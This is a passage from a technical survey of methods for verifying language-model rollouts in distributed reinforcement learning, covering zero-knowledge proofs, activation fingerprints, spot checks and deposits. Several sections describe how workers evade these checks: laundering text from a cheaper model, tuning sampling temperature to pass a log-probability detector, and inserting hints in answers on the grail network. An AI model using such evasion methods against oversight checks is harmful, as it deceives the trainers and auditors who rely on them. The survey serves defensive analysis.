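| zkLLM, one text of 2,048 tokens | 188 kB | 2.3 GB |
| TOPLOC | – | 0.2 GB |

FlashProve's individual proofs are much smaller than Sable's, but each covers so few tokens that the total is about the same.

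At 380 GB per step, the trainer would continuously receive about 2.4 gigabits per second, which is a lot for a single server but not for a data centre. Each of 350 proving machines would upload only about 1.1 GB per step, at about 7 megabits per second. By comparison, each INTELLECT-2 worker downloaded 62 GB of weights per step. Sending only the weights that changed could cut this download by more than a factor of 100, making it smaller than the proof upload.

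Storing all the proofs from 480 steps would take about 180 TB. The trainer could delete each proof after checking it, unless an auditor wanted to check the run later.

Checking the proofs takes much less computation than making them. Sable's verifier takes 27 seconds on one processor core to check a proof of four texts, so checking a training step would take about 11 core-hours, and 32 cores could keep up with training. FlashProve's verifier takes 21 seconds per window. At one window per 1,024 tokens, checking a step would take 140 core-hours, and keeping up would require about 400 cores.

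### Memory, and who makes the proofs

Four RTX 3090s, with 24 GB of memory each, were enough to contribute rollouts to INTELLECT-2. Sable needs at least 37 GiB on a single GPU and over 100 GiB in the host computer, and FlashProve needs even more host memory. Many machines that could generate rollouts therefore could not prove them.

The trainer could pay the owners of other machines to do the proving, since anyone who has the weights, the prompt, the seed and the finished rollout can make the proof. Splitting the work this way would still let people with modest hardware take part, which is one of the main attractions of distributed reinforcement learning.

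Separating the worker from the prover would also make blame harder to assign. If a worker has to prove its own rollout and fails, the trainer can reject the rollout and penalise the worker. With a separate prover, a missing proof could mean either that the worker sent a false text or that the prover failed to prove a correct one. The trainer could give the same rollout to a second prover to find out which happened.

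Provers must also keep the weights that generated the tokens until they finish the proof. INTELLECT-2's relay servers stored only the last five versions, so a prover that fell further behind would need its own copies. Each version would take about 31 GB in 8-bit integers.

### How long would the trainer wait?

Proofs are too slow for a customer waiting for an answer, but a trainer whose steps take 21 minutes can wait much longer. FlashProve takes about 80 seconds to prove and verify a single next token, according to *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a method where the server only has to run ordinary inference.

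With enough GPUs, the delay depends on how long one proof takes. Making and checking a Sable proof would delay each rollout by about 5 to 7 minutes, plus upload time. In INTELLECT-2's main run, collecting enough checked rollouts for a batch took 29 minutes after each weight broadcast, and the fingerprint checks usually took under a minute. The proofs would make the rollouts about a third of a step older, which should do little harm, since training worked just as well in the earlier tests with weights up to four steps old.

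Without extra GPUs, the workers would fall far behind. One GPU running SGLang can generate about 325,000 tokens in 10 minutes, but proving them on the same GPU would take about 96 minutes, or more than four steps. If every worker alternated between generating and proving, the run would slow to about a tenth of its speed.

A trainer could also use rollouts immediately and check the proofs when they arrive. If a proof were invalid or missing, the trainer would have to either keep an update that included a suspicious rollout or go back to earlier weights and repeat the steps since then.

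## When is a proof better than recomputing the rollout?

The trainer has the weights, so it can check a rollout with a single prefill, which takes far less computation than a proof. For 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg reports 0.46 seconds for a prefill on one GPU with SGLang in FP8, while checking a Sable proof takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Making the proof would also take 200 times as much GPU work as the prefill, and would save the trainer only about half a second of GPU time.

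Proofs are worth considering mainly when the person who needs convincing doesn't have the weights or a GPU, or doesn't trust whoever did the recomputing. Otherwise the trainer can choose among several checks that take less compute than a proof, though each leaves some things unverified.

### Recomputation by the trainer

Many trainers already run the policy over every rollout to get log-probabilities for the update, but this pass isn't quite suitable as a check. In INTELLECT-2, according to Jaghouar and colleagues, the trainer used the weights it had at the start of the update, while the workers had used weights at least two steps older, so the probabilities differ a little even for honest rollouts. A precise comparison needs a separate prefill with the old weights, which INTELLECT-2's validators ran.

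The extra prefill costs little. The table gives estimates for the 24.6 million tokens of one INTELLECT-2 step, using Solberg's timings and a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour:

| Task | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the rollouts (SGLang) | 12.6 | $31 |
| Recompute them in FP8 (SGLang) | 0.8 | $2 |
| Recompute them with the integer model | 2.6 | $6 |
| Make Sable proofs for them | 121 | $300 |

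INTELLECT-2's workers used 16-bit weights, so a prefill at that precision might take about twice as long as the FP8 prefill. It would still take about an eighth as long as generation.

In floating point, the trainer has to tolerate small differences between its own results and the worker's. Sable's integer model removes these differences, so the trainer can prefill the rollout, apply the sampling rule with the seed it chose, and require every token to match. Barring hardware faults, an honest rollout always passes and any other text fails at the first wrong token, so the check has no soundness error. It also needs neither a proof nor a weight commitment. If workers run an integer model so that they can prove their rollouts, the trainer therefore doesn't need those proofs for its own purposes.

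Faster verification does little to change this. According to the figures noze lists, Attestable's proofs take less than a second to check, while a prefill of 16,384 tokens would take at least 1.8 seconds on a GPU. But this would save the trainer at most a few dollars per step, and making the proofs would cost far more.

Quick checking matters more to someone without a GPU. Running Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens takes about 133 trillion multiplications. A processor core that does 100 billion per second would need 22 minutes and about 31 GB of memory for 8-bit weights. Checking a Sable proof on the same core takes 18.8 seconds.

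### Fingerprints of internal values

Exact recomputation only works if the worker runs the integer model, which generates text about a fifth more slowly than an ordinary engine and behaves slightly differently from the original model. Existing reinforcement-learning networks instead let workers use floating-point engines and check their output by comparing approximate fingerprints.

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC, in which the worker sends a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. To make it, the worker takes the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer and finds a polynomial that passes through them, with each value's position as the input. The polynomial's 128 coefficients, at two bytes each, make up nearly all of the fingerprint. A validator prefills the text, finds the largest values in its own results and checks that the polynomial gives roughly the same numbers at those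 positions. Jaghouar and colleagues computed the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept generating, which reduced throughput by only about 1%.

TOPLOC's ability to detect quantized models seems to depend on how its threshold is set. Jaghouar and colleagues write that it detects them reliably, but Karvonen and colleagues object that it uses a single threshold for all models and misses small changes such as quantization. When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated a threshold for each model, they detected 4-bit quantization from the same fingerprints within a few tokens.

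Activation-DiFR is a compact fingerprint that projects the model's internal values onto a few random directions. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization. In a harder test, the worker stored its keys and values in 8 bits and used a different type of GPU from the verifier. Activation-DiFR then needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

Fingerprints of this kind can't detect laundering, where a cheap model writes the text and the real model only reads it, because the real model still produces the fingerprints. Laundering can save money, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that there is no financial motive for it because the worker still has to pay for a pass through the real model. That pass is a prefill, which costs only a fifth to a third as much as decoding. If a small model can write the text for 10% of the normal cost, the whole job costs 30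 to 43% as much as honest generation. A worker who wants to influence the training may not care about the cost.

### Checks on the chosen tokens

INTELLECT-2 therefore added two checks on sampling. The first uses the probabilities the policy assigns to the tokens in the rollout. If the policy generated the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. If a smaller model generated it, a second cluster appears near 0.

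The second check requires a rollout to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the policy gave a probability above 0.1. An honest policy will occasionally sample a less likely stop token and have its rollout rejected, while a worker can stop early without failing the check wherever the stop token's probability exceeds 0.1.

The validators also checked that reported rewards fell within set bounds. For coding tasks, the workers ran the tests themselves, so a false reward within those bounds would pass this check. A proof of inference wouldn't reveal it either, because the reward isn't part of the model's computation. To detect it, the trainer would have to score the answers again.

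Templar Research's *grail-v0* shows what happens when fingerprints are the main defence. Grail is a training network in which anonymous workers earn rewards for rollouts. For each token that a validator challenges, the worker takes the 32 largest internal values and sorts them by size into numbered buckets, which gives integers $b_i$ between −15 and 15. It then combines them into a four-byte sketch:

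$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i b_i$$

The coefficients $r_i$ are random integers between −127 and 127. The buckets get wider as the values get larger, so small rounding differences seldom move a value into a different bucket. The validator computes its own sketch and accepts the worker's if the two differ by no more than about 50 to 100.

Templar Research puts the difficulty of forging a proof at 148 bits. A sketch can take 121,921 values, of which at most 201 are acceptable, so a random guess would succeed 0.16% of the time on each of the 16 tokens the validator challenges. This calculation treats all values as equally likely, but a sketch is a sum of random positive and negative terms, and such sums cluster around zero. A worker that always answered 0 would succeed at least 1.3% of the time on each token, which lowers the difficulty to about 100 bits at best. Blind guessing is still infeasible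 at that level. Neither figure measures the chance that a slightly altered model would pass.

Workers found ways around the sketches early in the deployment. Some generated their rollouts with a smaller model and used the required model only to compute the sketches. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to insert hints or the solution. Answers became much shorter because the model no longer had to work out the result.

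Templar Research responded by adding a check on the probabilities of the chosen tokens. It uses their median and 10th percentile (the value that a tenth of them fall below), both for the whole answer and for its beginning. The network immediately bans a worker for about two hours if a sketch fails, since honest workers almost never fail that check. The probability check produces some false alarms, so the network bans a worker only when a significant share of its sampled rollouts fail. Validators also recompute the rewards.

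The trainer uses new rollouts while the validators are still checking them, so a cheat can affect one window of about six minutes. Templar Research found that this didn't destabilise training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* describes later tests on the same network, in which 7-billion-parameter models improved by 50.1 percentage points on mathematics problems and 49.4 on coding problems. Training can evidently succeed with such checks, though these gains don't measure how many bad rollouts got through.

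### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

A worker who knows which statistic on token probabilities the validator uses can aim for an acceptable value. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B by adjusting its sampling temperature until its tokens had the same average log-probability as those of the original model. A detector that relied on this average then did little better than chance.

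Their main method, Token-DiFR, avoids the problem by fixing the seed. The verifier can then regenerate the random numbers that the Gumbel-max trick adds to the logits, prefill the text, and find the token with the highest total at each position. If the worker picked a different token, the verifier measures how far that token's total fell below the highest.

Suppose the totals for tokens A, B and C are 2.10, 2.09 and 0.40, so the verifier would pick A. If the worker submitted B, the gap is 0.01, which a rounding difference could explain. If it submitted C, the gap is 1.70, which rounding is much less likely to explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

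Recomputing a rollout takes the verifier one prefill, and the worker has nothing extra to compute or send. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish workers running 4-bit models from honest workers almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit storage of keys and values took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest changes were harder to detect when honest workers used different types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of A100s and H200s, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though scores that gave more weight to rare large gaps did better.

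Karvonen and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 1%. If a trainer tested each of INTELLECT-2's 4,096 rollouts per step separately, it would wrongly flag about 41 per step even if all were honest. It could pool all of a worker's rollouts instead, but a single bad rollout might then change the average too little to detect. The method is much better at catching a worker who always cheats than at certifying a single rollout.

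Inexact recomputation also leaves the worker some freedom. Honest runs can differ at up to 40 positions in a 2,000-token rollout, usually with two or three plausible candidates at each, so the worker can defend more than one choice. Even with only two candidates at each, three such positions give eight versions of an answer, and the worker could submit the one it prefers. Exact recomputation and proofs of sampling both prevent this because only one text is correct.

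### Opening a few intermediate values

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that, unlike those so far, doesn't require the verifier to run the model. The worker puts every intermediate value of the computation into a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root hash. The verifier then picks a random output value and asks the worker to reveal it, along with the weights and all the previous-layer values used to compute it. The verifier recomputes the output value, picks one of those previous-layer values at random, and repeats the process until it reaches the prompt.

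On an RTX 3090, committing to the values of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the same machine to prove the model's inference. Checking a path took about 12 milliseconds, and checking a zkLLM proof took 2.36 seconds. The evidence is larger than a zkLLM proof, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, but half of it is weights that a trainer would already have. The committed arrays have 64 rows each, which implies a text of 64 tokens. If hashing time grows in proportion to length, committing to the values for 2,000 tokens would take about 0.2 seconds.

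The method works well against a worker that runs another model and commits honestly to that model's values. In the paper's tests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B differed from the base version along every path tested. The tests also included values forged for the right model by numerical optimisation, and none of the 3.5 million paths through these forgeries came close to passing.

The guarantee is much weaker against a worker who changes only a few values. If the worker alters one value in a layer of width $N$, a random path finds it with probability at most $1/N$. For the widest layers of Qwen2.5-32B, $N$ is 27,648, so the verifier would need about 127,000 paths to have a 99% chance of finding the change, and would recompute nearly the whole layer in the process. The paper leaves protecting language model inference against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. A rollout also has thousands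 of positions, and a path from one output value doesn't check the sampling decision made at any of them.

### A second worker as referee's witness

The same paper describes refereed delegation, in which two servers do the same computation. If they agree, the client accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee searches for the first step where their records differ, halving the range each round. A 2,000-token rollout in a 64-layer model involves 128,000 layer computations, so 17 rounds are enough to find the disputed one. The referee then recomputes only that step to determine which server was wrong.

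This requires at least one honest worker and, as Solberg notes, a deterministic computation. With an ordinary floating-point engine, two honest workers could get different results through rounding alone. The integer model solves that problem, but two workers could still collude, or one owner could register both. In an open network, the trainer would have to pair workers at random and prevent anyone from controlling a large share of the pool.

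In refereed delegation, the second worker can check the text with a prefill instead of generating it again. But a trainer with a GPU could run that prefill itself, without trusting anybody. Refereed delegation is more useful when the referee can run a single step of the computation but not all of it, as when the referee is a program on a blockchain.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors and GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, can isolate a program from the machine's owner and use a key from the manufacturer to sign a statement about which program they loaded. A worker's machine could sign that it ran the approved inference engine with the right weights. The trainer would only have to check the signature, and the statement could cover sampling, tool calls and scoring if the approved program included them.

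Unlike a proof, trusted hardware can also keep the weights secret from the worker, because an isolated program can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them where the machine's owner can't read them.

The trainer has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the isolation. An attacker with physical access may be able to extract secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. For this reason, *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) adds occasional zero-knowledge checks and a period in which results can be challenged. Requiring trusted hardware would also exclude many of the people that open training runs are meant to attract, because consumer cards like the RTX 3090 don't have it.

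### Verifiers who can't run the model

Proofs become more attractive when the verifier can't recompute anything, but there are alternatives in this case too. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on systems that let a server run a model on an encrypted prompt. The user hides a few test tokens, as few as three, at random places in the prompt and arranges the attention step so that they don't affect the real text. The server returns logits for every token without knowing which ones are tests. The user then compares the test logits with a list that a trusted party computed in advance.

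The comparison is sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning, which produced a distance of at least 471 on the paper's measure, while rounding differences between honest runs came to at most 10.91. For one pass through Llama-2-7B, a related protocol was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge system.

However, the guarantee has a large gap. If the server skips one random token in a 100-token prompt with three test tokens, it has a 97% chance of avoiding all three test tokens. The method would also suit reinforcement learning badly, because the trusted party would need to compute a new list after every weight update, and a trainer with its own copy of the weights doesn't need encrypted prompts.

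### Secret weights and outside auditors

The clearest case for a proof is when an auditor has to check a company's rollouts but may not see its model. For instance, a regulator might want to know whether the company's training texts came from the model it declared. Without the weights, the auditor can't recompute the rollouts or check them with fingerprints or shared seeds, but could verify a zero-knowledge proof. The auditor would still need to know that the weight commitment belongs to the real model, because a proof about private weights only establishes that some weights exist that fit the output (*Hollow-LLM Attack*, 2026).

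If the organisers of an open run keep every version of the weights and every rollout, anyone with a GPU can audit the run later by repeating the checks. For 480 steps of INTELLECT-2, Sable's proofs would take up 180 TB. The weights would take up about 30 TB, or probably less than 1 TB if the organisers stored only the values that changed. With the integer model, recomputing all the rollouts would cost about $3,100, compared with $146,000 to prove them. An auditor could also check a random sample for much less.

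### Disputes over payment

INTELLECT-2 penalised workers when a trusted validator rejected their files. A rejection could be wrong, for example if an unusual GPU pushed a worker's fingerprints just outside the tolerance or the validator used the wrong version of the weights. The worker then had no independent way to show that it had done the work.

A proof would let the worker convince anyone who has the weight commitment, including a court or a program that holds the payment in escrow. Sable partly suits this purpose because anyone can recompute its commitment from published weights, so the worker doesn't have to trust the coordinator to provide the right one. But a 135 MiB proof is too large for a typical blockchain program to check directly.

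Besides the proof, the worker would have to show that the coordinator assigned it this task and seed, for example with a signed message, and that it delivered the rollout on time. Otherwise, the coordinator could accept that the text was correct and still refuse to pay.

### Workers who distrust the coordinator

On grail, rewards grow more than proportionally with the number of valid rollouts, to discourage owners from splitting their machines among several accounts. An unfair rejection therefore reduces a worker's reward by a larger percentage than the share of its rollouts rejected. If rewards grew with the square of the count, for example, a worker that lost 10% of its rollouts would lose about 19% of its reward. Workers may also worry that the coordinator could favour its friends by accepting rollouts that should have failed.

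If every accepted rollout came with a public proof, outsiders could detect false acceptances without running the model, and a worker with a valid proof could contest a rejection. The coordinator could still leave valid rollouts out of the training data or change the weights in some other way. Workers who wanted assurance about the finished model would also need evidence about the training updates, which a proof of inference doesn't provide.

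## What could make proofs cheaper?

Proving would take less time if trainers asked for fewer proofs or developers built faster provers. So far, asking for fewer proofs saves more time. If workers prove a random 1% of their rollouts, the proving work falls by a factor of 100. The newest provers are only 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM was in 2024, and part of that speedup came from better GPUs.

### Proving a random sample

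A spot check works only if workers can't tell in advance which rollouts they will have to prove. Each worker therefore submits all its rollouts first, so it can't change their text later. The trainer then picks each rollout with probability $q$, and the worker proves the ones picked.

A false rollout escapes selection with probability $1-q$, so $k$ false rollouts all escape with probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is

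$$P = 1-(1-q)^k$$

The table applies this to Sable's overhead of 50 and to the estimated $300 for proving one INTELLECT-2 step in full:

| Share proved | Overhead | Cost per step | Catches 1 false rollout | Catches 10 | Catches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | $30 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 2.5 | $15 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 0.5 | $3 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Full proving takes about 8 to 17 times as long as the original computation when that computation is generating rollouts rather than mostly prefill, so proving 1% of rollouts would add about 8 to 17% to the cost of generation. The true figure would be a little higher because a worker with only one rollout to prove can't fill a batch.

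With $q$ at 1%, a worker who falsifies 41 rollouts in every step has a 34% chance of being caught in the first step and a 98% chance of being caught within ten steps. But a worker who submits only one false rollout has a 99% chance of going undetected.

### How large a deposit deters cheating?

Suppose each false rollout saves the worker an amount $g$ in computing costs. If any proof fails, the trainer takes the worker's deposit $D$ and withholds payment for the whole batch. As long as that payment is worth at least as much as the savings, the worker's expected gain from $k$ false rollouts is at most

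$$(1-q)^k\,k g - \left[1-(1-q)^k\right] D$$

For a single false rollout, this is negative when

$$D > \frac{1-q}{q}\, g$$

At $q = 1\%$, the deposit must be more than 99 times the saving to deter a single false rollout. A worker who cheats more often is easier to deter, and for 100 false rollouts a deposit of 58 times the saving on one rollout is enough. Splitting the false rollouts among many accounts doesn't help the worker if every account needs its own deposit.

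These deposits can be small. Generating one INTELLECT-2 rollout costs about 0.8 cents, and a worker can't save more than that by faking it, so a deposit of about 80 cents would make faking unprofitable. The deposit would have to be larger if workers earn more for right answers or want to influence the model, and the trainer may not know how much that influence is worth.

Several other conditions must hold. An honest worker must be able to prove any rollout after generating it, so workers have to run the integer model. Somebody must keep the prompts, seeds and weights until the proofs are finished. A missing proof must count as a failed one, because a worker asked to prove a false rollout could otherwise blame a crash. The trainer must be able to collect the penalty, which it can't do from an anonymous worker who has deposited nothing.

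Finally, the trainer must be able to tolerate a few false rollouts, so spot checks can't support a claim that every training text came from the declared model.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists "commit first, prove later" as an open problem. One difficulty is storage. The paper describes a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values as it runs and later repeats random parts of the computation in trusted hardware. The commitments add 11 to 36% to training time, and the system stores 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 samples for a 14-billion-parameter model. Rollouts from an integer model avoid the storage problem because anyone with the weights can recompute every intermediate value from the text.

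For a trainer with its own GPU, recomputing rollouts still takes less compute than proving them. Recomputing all the rollouts of an INTELLECT-2 step with the integer model takes about 2.6 GPU-hours, the same as proving 2% of them.

### Proving only in a dispute

A system can also rely on checks that take less computation than a proof, and require a proof only when those checks are inconclusive. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a network where strangers run language models for one another. One worker generates a text, and several others check it with a prefill. A public random function assigns these roles. Each checker commits to its own internal values before learning which of them it must reveal, so it can't vote without doing the work.

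A program on a blockchain compares the revealed values and counts the votes. If most checkers accept the text, it stands. If most reject it and their own values agree with one another, the worker loses. If they reject it but their values disagree, the result stays open, and any checker may submit a zero-knowledge proof that the text is wrong. The program would then penalise the worker and pay the checker a bounty. Participants who leave must wait before withdrawing their deposits, so a late proof can still cost them money.

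A worker who loses the vote can ask for a second, larger group of checkers. If the second group accepts the text, the program penalises those who voted against it in the first round. Otherwise the worker pays for the extra round.

Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% as much compute as inference. Their latency figures for a 7-billion-parameter model suggest somewhat more, about 2.6%, since the checkers' prefill took 33 milliseconds and generation took 1,278. Their performance tests don't include the proof of an error. For that proof, they cite provers like zkLLM, which cover integer models, but VeriLLM lets workers use floating-point arithmetic and tolerates small differences. A proof could therefore settle a dispute only if the worker had agreed to run an integer model.

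With an integer model, a similar scheme could work for rollouts. The trainer would recompute every rollout and reject those that don't match, and a worker could contest a rejection with a proof. At Sable's speed, an average INTELLECT-2 rollout would take about 106 seconds and cost 7 cents to prove. If workers contested one rollout in a thousand, the proofs would cost about 30 cents per step. Whoever loses the dispute should pay for the proof, since a dishonest coordinator could otherwise keep rejecting valid rollouts and leave workers to pay for the proofs.

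### Fewer bits, about the same time

Quantization makes ordinary inference faster, so one might expect it to make proofs faster too. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, tested this with DeepProve on three sizes of GPT-2, using texts of 16 tokens and 32 CPU threads:

| Precision | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and activations | 104.5 s | 222.4 s | 525.6 s |
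| 8-bit weights | 102.7 s | 221.2 s | 524.6 s |
| 8-bit activations | 106.3 s | 228.3 s | 545.6 s |

Halving the precision of the weights saved less than 2% of proving time, and halving the precision of the activations, the numbers that pass from one operation to the next, made proving slightly slower. Each number takes up one field element whether it has 8 bits or 16, so the prover does the same number of multiplications and lookups. Extra bits add work only when a result no longer fits in the field and the prover has to split it.

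Lower precision can also severely degrade a model. Across nine models with up to 30 billion parameters, 8-bit weights raised perplexity by at most about 20%. With 8-bit activations, perplexity rose more than tenfold for most models. Most needed 12 or 14 bits to stay close to the original. Sable's models use 8-bit activations and degrade far less, so how a designer scales the numbers probably matters as much as the number of bits.

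Smaller lookup tables didn't help much either. Cutting GPT-2 Small's tables for softmax and the activation function from 65,536 entries to 256 changed the total time by about two seconds. Increasing them to 16.8 million entries made proving take 2.6 times as long, partly because the small benchmark spread the work of handling the large tables over only 0.8 million lookups. Sable's table has 67 million rows, but a 4,096-token proof spreads that work over 108 billion lookups.

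A lookup table that is too coarse can make a model's predictions much worse. In one normalisation step of Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461, so a 16-bit table, which has 65,536 entries, had one for roughly every whole number. Two thirds of the inputs were so small that they rounded to zero. With 16-bit tables throughout, the model's perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. Using 24-bit inputs for the normalisation tables alone brought it back to normal. Sable avoids this problem by rescaling each number before looking it up.

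Text length had a much larger effect than precision. Increasing it from 4 tokens to 32 raised GPT-2 Small's proving time from 73 to 126 seconds but cut the time per token from 18 seconds to 4.

Quantization saves the most proving time by replacing floating-point numbers with integers, which every prover for language models already uses for matrix products. Yoon and colleagues estimate that proving one token's matrix products in a single layer of Qwen2.5-14B would take 34 hours in floating point. Proving them with integers took 95 seconds.

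### Models designed for proofs

Designers could build models without the operations that are hard to prove. The HND transformer, whose inference Liang and colleagues prove with GKR, replaces the activation function with a quadratic polynomial. Its attention step multiplies queries by keys and scales the results, without exponentials. A small separate network computes the scaling factors, and the proof does not cover how they are computed.

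This has not yet produced a speedup. For a 124-million-parameter model and an 8-token text, proving all 12 layers took 1,093 seconds, or 137 seconds per token. The prover is an unoptimised reference version, and Liang and colleagues claim no advantage over other systems. For one layer of a smaller, 32-million-parameter model, checking the proof took 2.3 times as long as repeating the computation.

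The design also avoids proving the rounding steps by publishing every rounded value and remainder for the verifier to check. These values take up about 2 MB per token in the smaller model, so a 6,000-token rollout would need at least 12 GB.

The integer version of the smaller model stays within 0.014% of the floating-point version, but both are HND transformers. The comparison doesn't measure how much worse an HND transformer predicts text than an ordinary one, so the loss of accuracy from switching is unknown. A trainer would also have to build the policy as an HND transformer from the start or convert an existing model.

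A perfect replacement for softmax would still have limited benefits in Sable, because exponentials make up less than half of all lookups even at 16,384 tokens.

### One proof in many pieces

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits zkGPT's proof into pieces that separate processor cores can work on in parallel. The prover first runs the model and commits to the values at each boundary between pieces. The proofs on both sides of a boundary use the same commitment, so they must agree on those values. The prover can also split a long text by position, with later pieces using the committed keys and values from earlier ones.

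On a machine with 192 cores, splitting GPT-2 into its 12 layers cut the proving time for 64 tokens from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds. For 256 tokens, splitting the model into 48 pieces gave the largest speedup, 6.84-fold. Splitting doesn't change the function the model computes, so the model loses no accuracy.

The gain is smaller for someone who has to prove thousands of rollouts. The prover still does nearly the same number of operations and saves time by keeping more cores busy, but a large batch of rollouts already provides plenty of independent work for those cores. The split proof took 55.9 seconds with 16 cores and 30.6 seconds with 192, so twelve times as many cores made it less than twice as fast.

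The slow baseline may also make the improvement look larger than it is. zkGPT took 146.9 seconds in this comparison with 32 threads, while Qu and colleagues reported 21.8 seconds with 32 threads, probably for 32 tokens. If so, the best time for 64 tokens is only about 1.4 times as fast per token as the time they reported.

The saving in memory may be more useful, because memory is a serious obstacle for long texts. Proving the pieces one after another reduced peak memory for 256 tokens from 532 GB to 66 GB, though it took 1.4 times as long. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a model with only 270 million parameters, it needed 60 GB of host memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024.

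Recursion, which proves that a verifier accepted earlier proofs, would shrink the proofs but add to the prover's work. Checking a 135 MiB Sable proof can require hashing as many as 2 million 64-byte blocks, and a recursive prover would have to prove each of those steps. Spot checks are a simpler way to reduce the data. Checking 1% of the texts in an INTELLECT-2 step would reduce the total size of Sable's single-text proofs from 850 GB to 8.5 GB.

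### Faster parts, slower whole

Special hardware has greatly sped up parts of a proof. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs, including custom chips that run up to 2,756 times as fast as software on a CPU. Only three were tested on neural networks, all for image recognition rather than language modeling. Nine mainly accelerate elliptic-curve operations or a transform that sumcheck-based provers largely avoid, and none was built around lookup arguments.

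A faster part helps only in proportion to its share of the work. If a part takes up a share $s$ of the proving time and becomes $a$ times as fast, the whole proof becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/a}$$

With $s = 25\%$ and $a = 8$, the factor is only 1.28. In practice, a GPU system called Chimera made sumcheck 8 times as fast, but complete proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast.

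The same limit applies to better GPU code. *zkDuel* (Narang, Daftardar and Reagen, 2026) speeds up a step of sumcheck that extends a line through two table entries to further points. If the entries are 7 and 10, the next values are 13 and 16, so the GPU can add 3 each time instead of multiplying. This made the sumcheck code 1.55 to 1.75 times as fast with 256-bit numbers. The paper tests the code on its own, not as part of proving a model. The gain may be smaller in the 31-bit fields that newer provers use, because multiplication takes less work there.

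Improvements can also cancel out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to the public zkLLM code and timed one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two changes saved 2.3 and 1.3 seconds, but the other two added 1.3 and 2.2, so the total fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also found that this version of the code accepted a proof after the weights were changed, so these timings are not for a complete proof.

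### Which costs remain?

Work on the weights is the easiest part to share among tokens. In Xia and colleagues' tests of VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps, openings of the weights took about 11.5 seconds throughout as the number of tokens rose from 64 to 2,048, while openings of intermediate values went from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds.

Larger batches have a limited effect. Sable's prover takes 92.5 seconds for one text and 253 seconds for four, which fits a fixed 39 seconds plus 53.5 seconds per text. Eliminating the fixed time would make the prover only 1.18 times as fast per text as it is with four texts.

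The remaining work depends mostly on activations and lookups. Using fewer weights per token reduces the computation needed for inference more than it reduces this work. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a tenth as many weights per token as Qwen2.5-32B but still needs about 40% as many lookups.

Sable's speed of 65 tokens per second corresponds to about 1.7 billion lookups per second. Xia and colleagues measured that even an A100, the older GPU that zkLLM used, can issue about 9.7 trillion integer instructions per second, or about 5,700 for each of Sable's lookups. Those instructions must also cover the sumchecks, commitments and hashing, but the figure suggests provers are not yet near a hard limit on arithmetic. Some steps have other bottlenecks. In the same tests, lookup code used at most 5% of the A100's memory bandwidth because its threads spent much of their time waiting for one another.

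Past progress is a poor guide to how fast provers will improve, because some of it probably came from better GPUs. The GPU used for Sable has 3.5 times as many cores as the one used for zkLLM. If its higher clock speed adds another factor of 1.5 to 2, hardware explains a factor of about 5 to 7 of Sable's 40- to 64-fold gain over zkLLM, and everything else explains roughly 6 to 12. This split is a rough guess, since nobody has published a test of both provers on the same GPU.

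Designers can't repeat some of the other gains. Moving from 255-bit to 31-bit fields cut each field multiplication from 64 word multiplications to one, but a much smaller field couldn't hold the model's sums, which in Sable can already reach a quarter of the prime. Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights, but designers can make that saving only once.

Better GPUs will make proofs cheaper, but they also speed up inference. The cost of proving relative to inference falls only if the circuits that provers use improve faster than those that run the model. Provers could instead use the matrix circuits that GPUs already have. TensorZKP does this and reports proofs 36 times as fast as on the GPU's ordinary cores, though the tests used general-purpose proofs rather than a language model.
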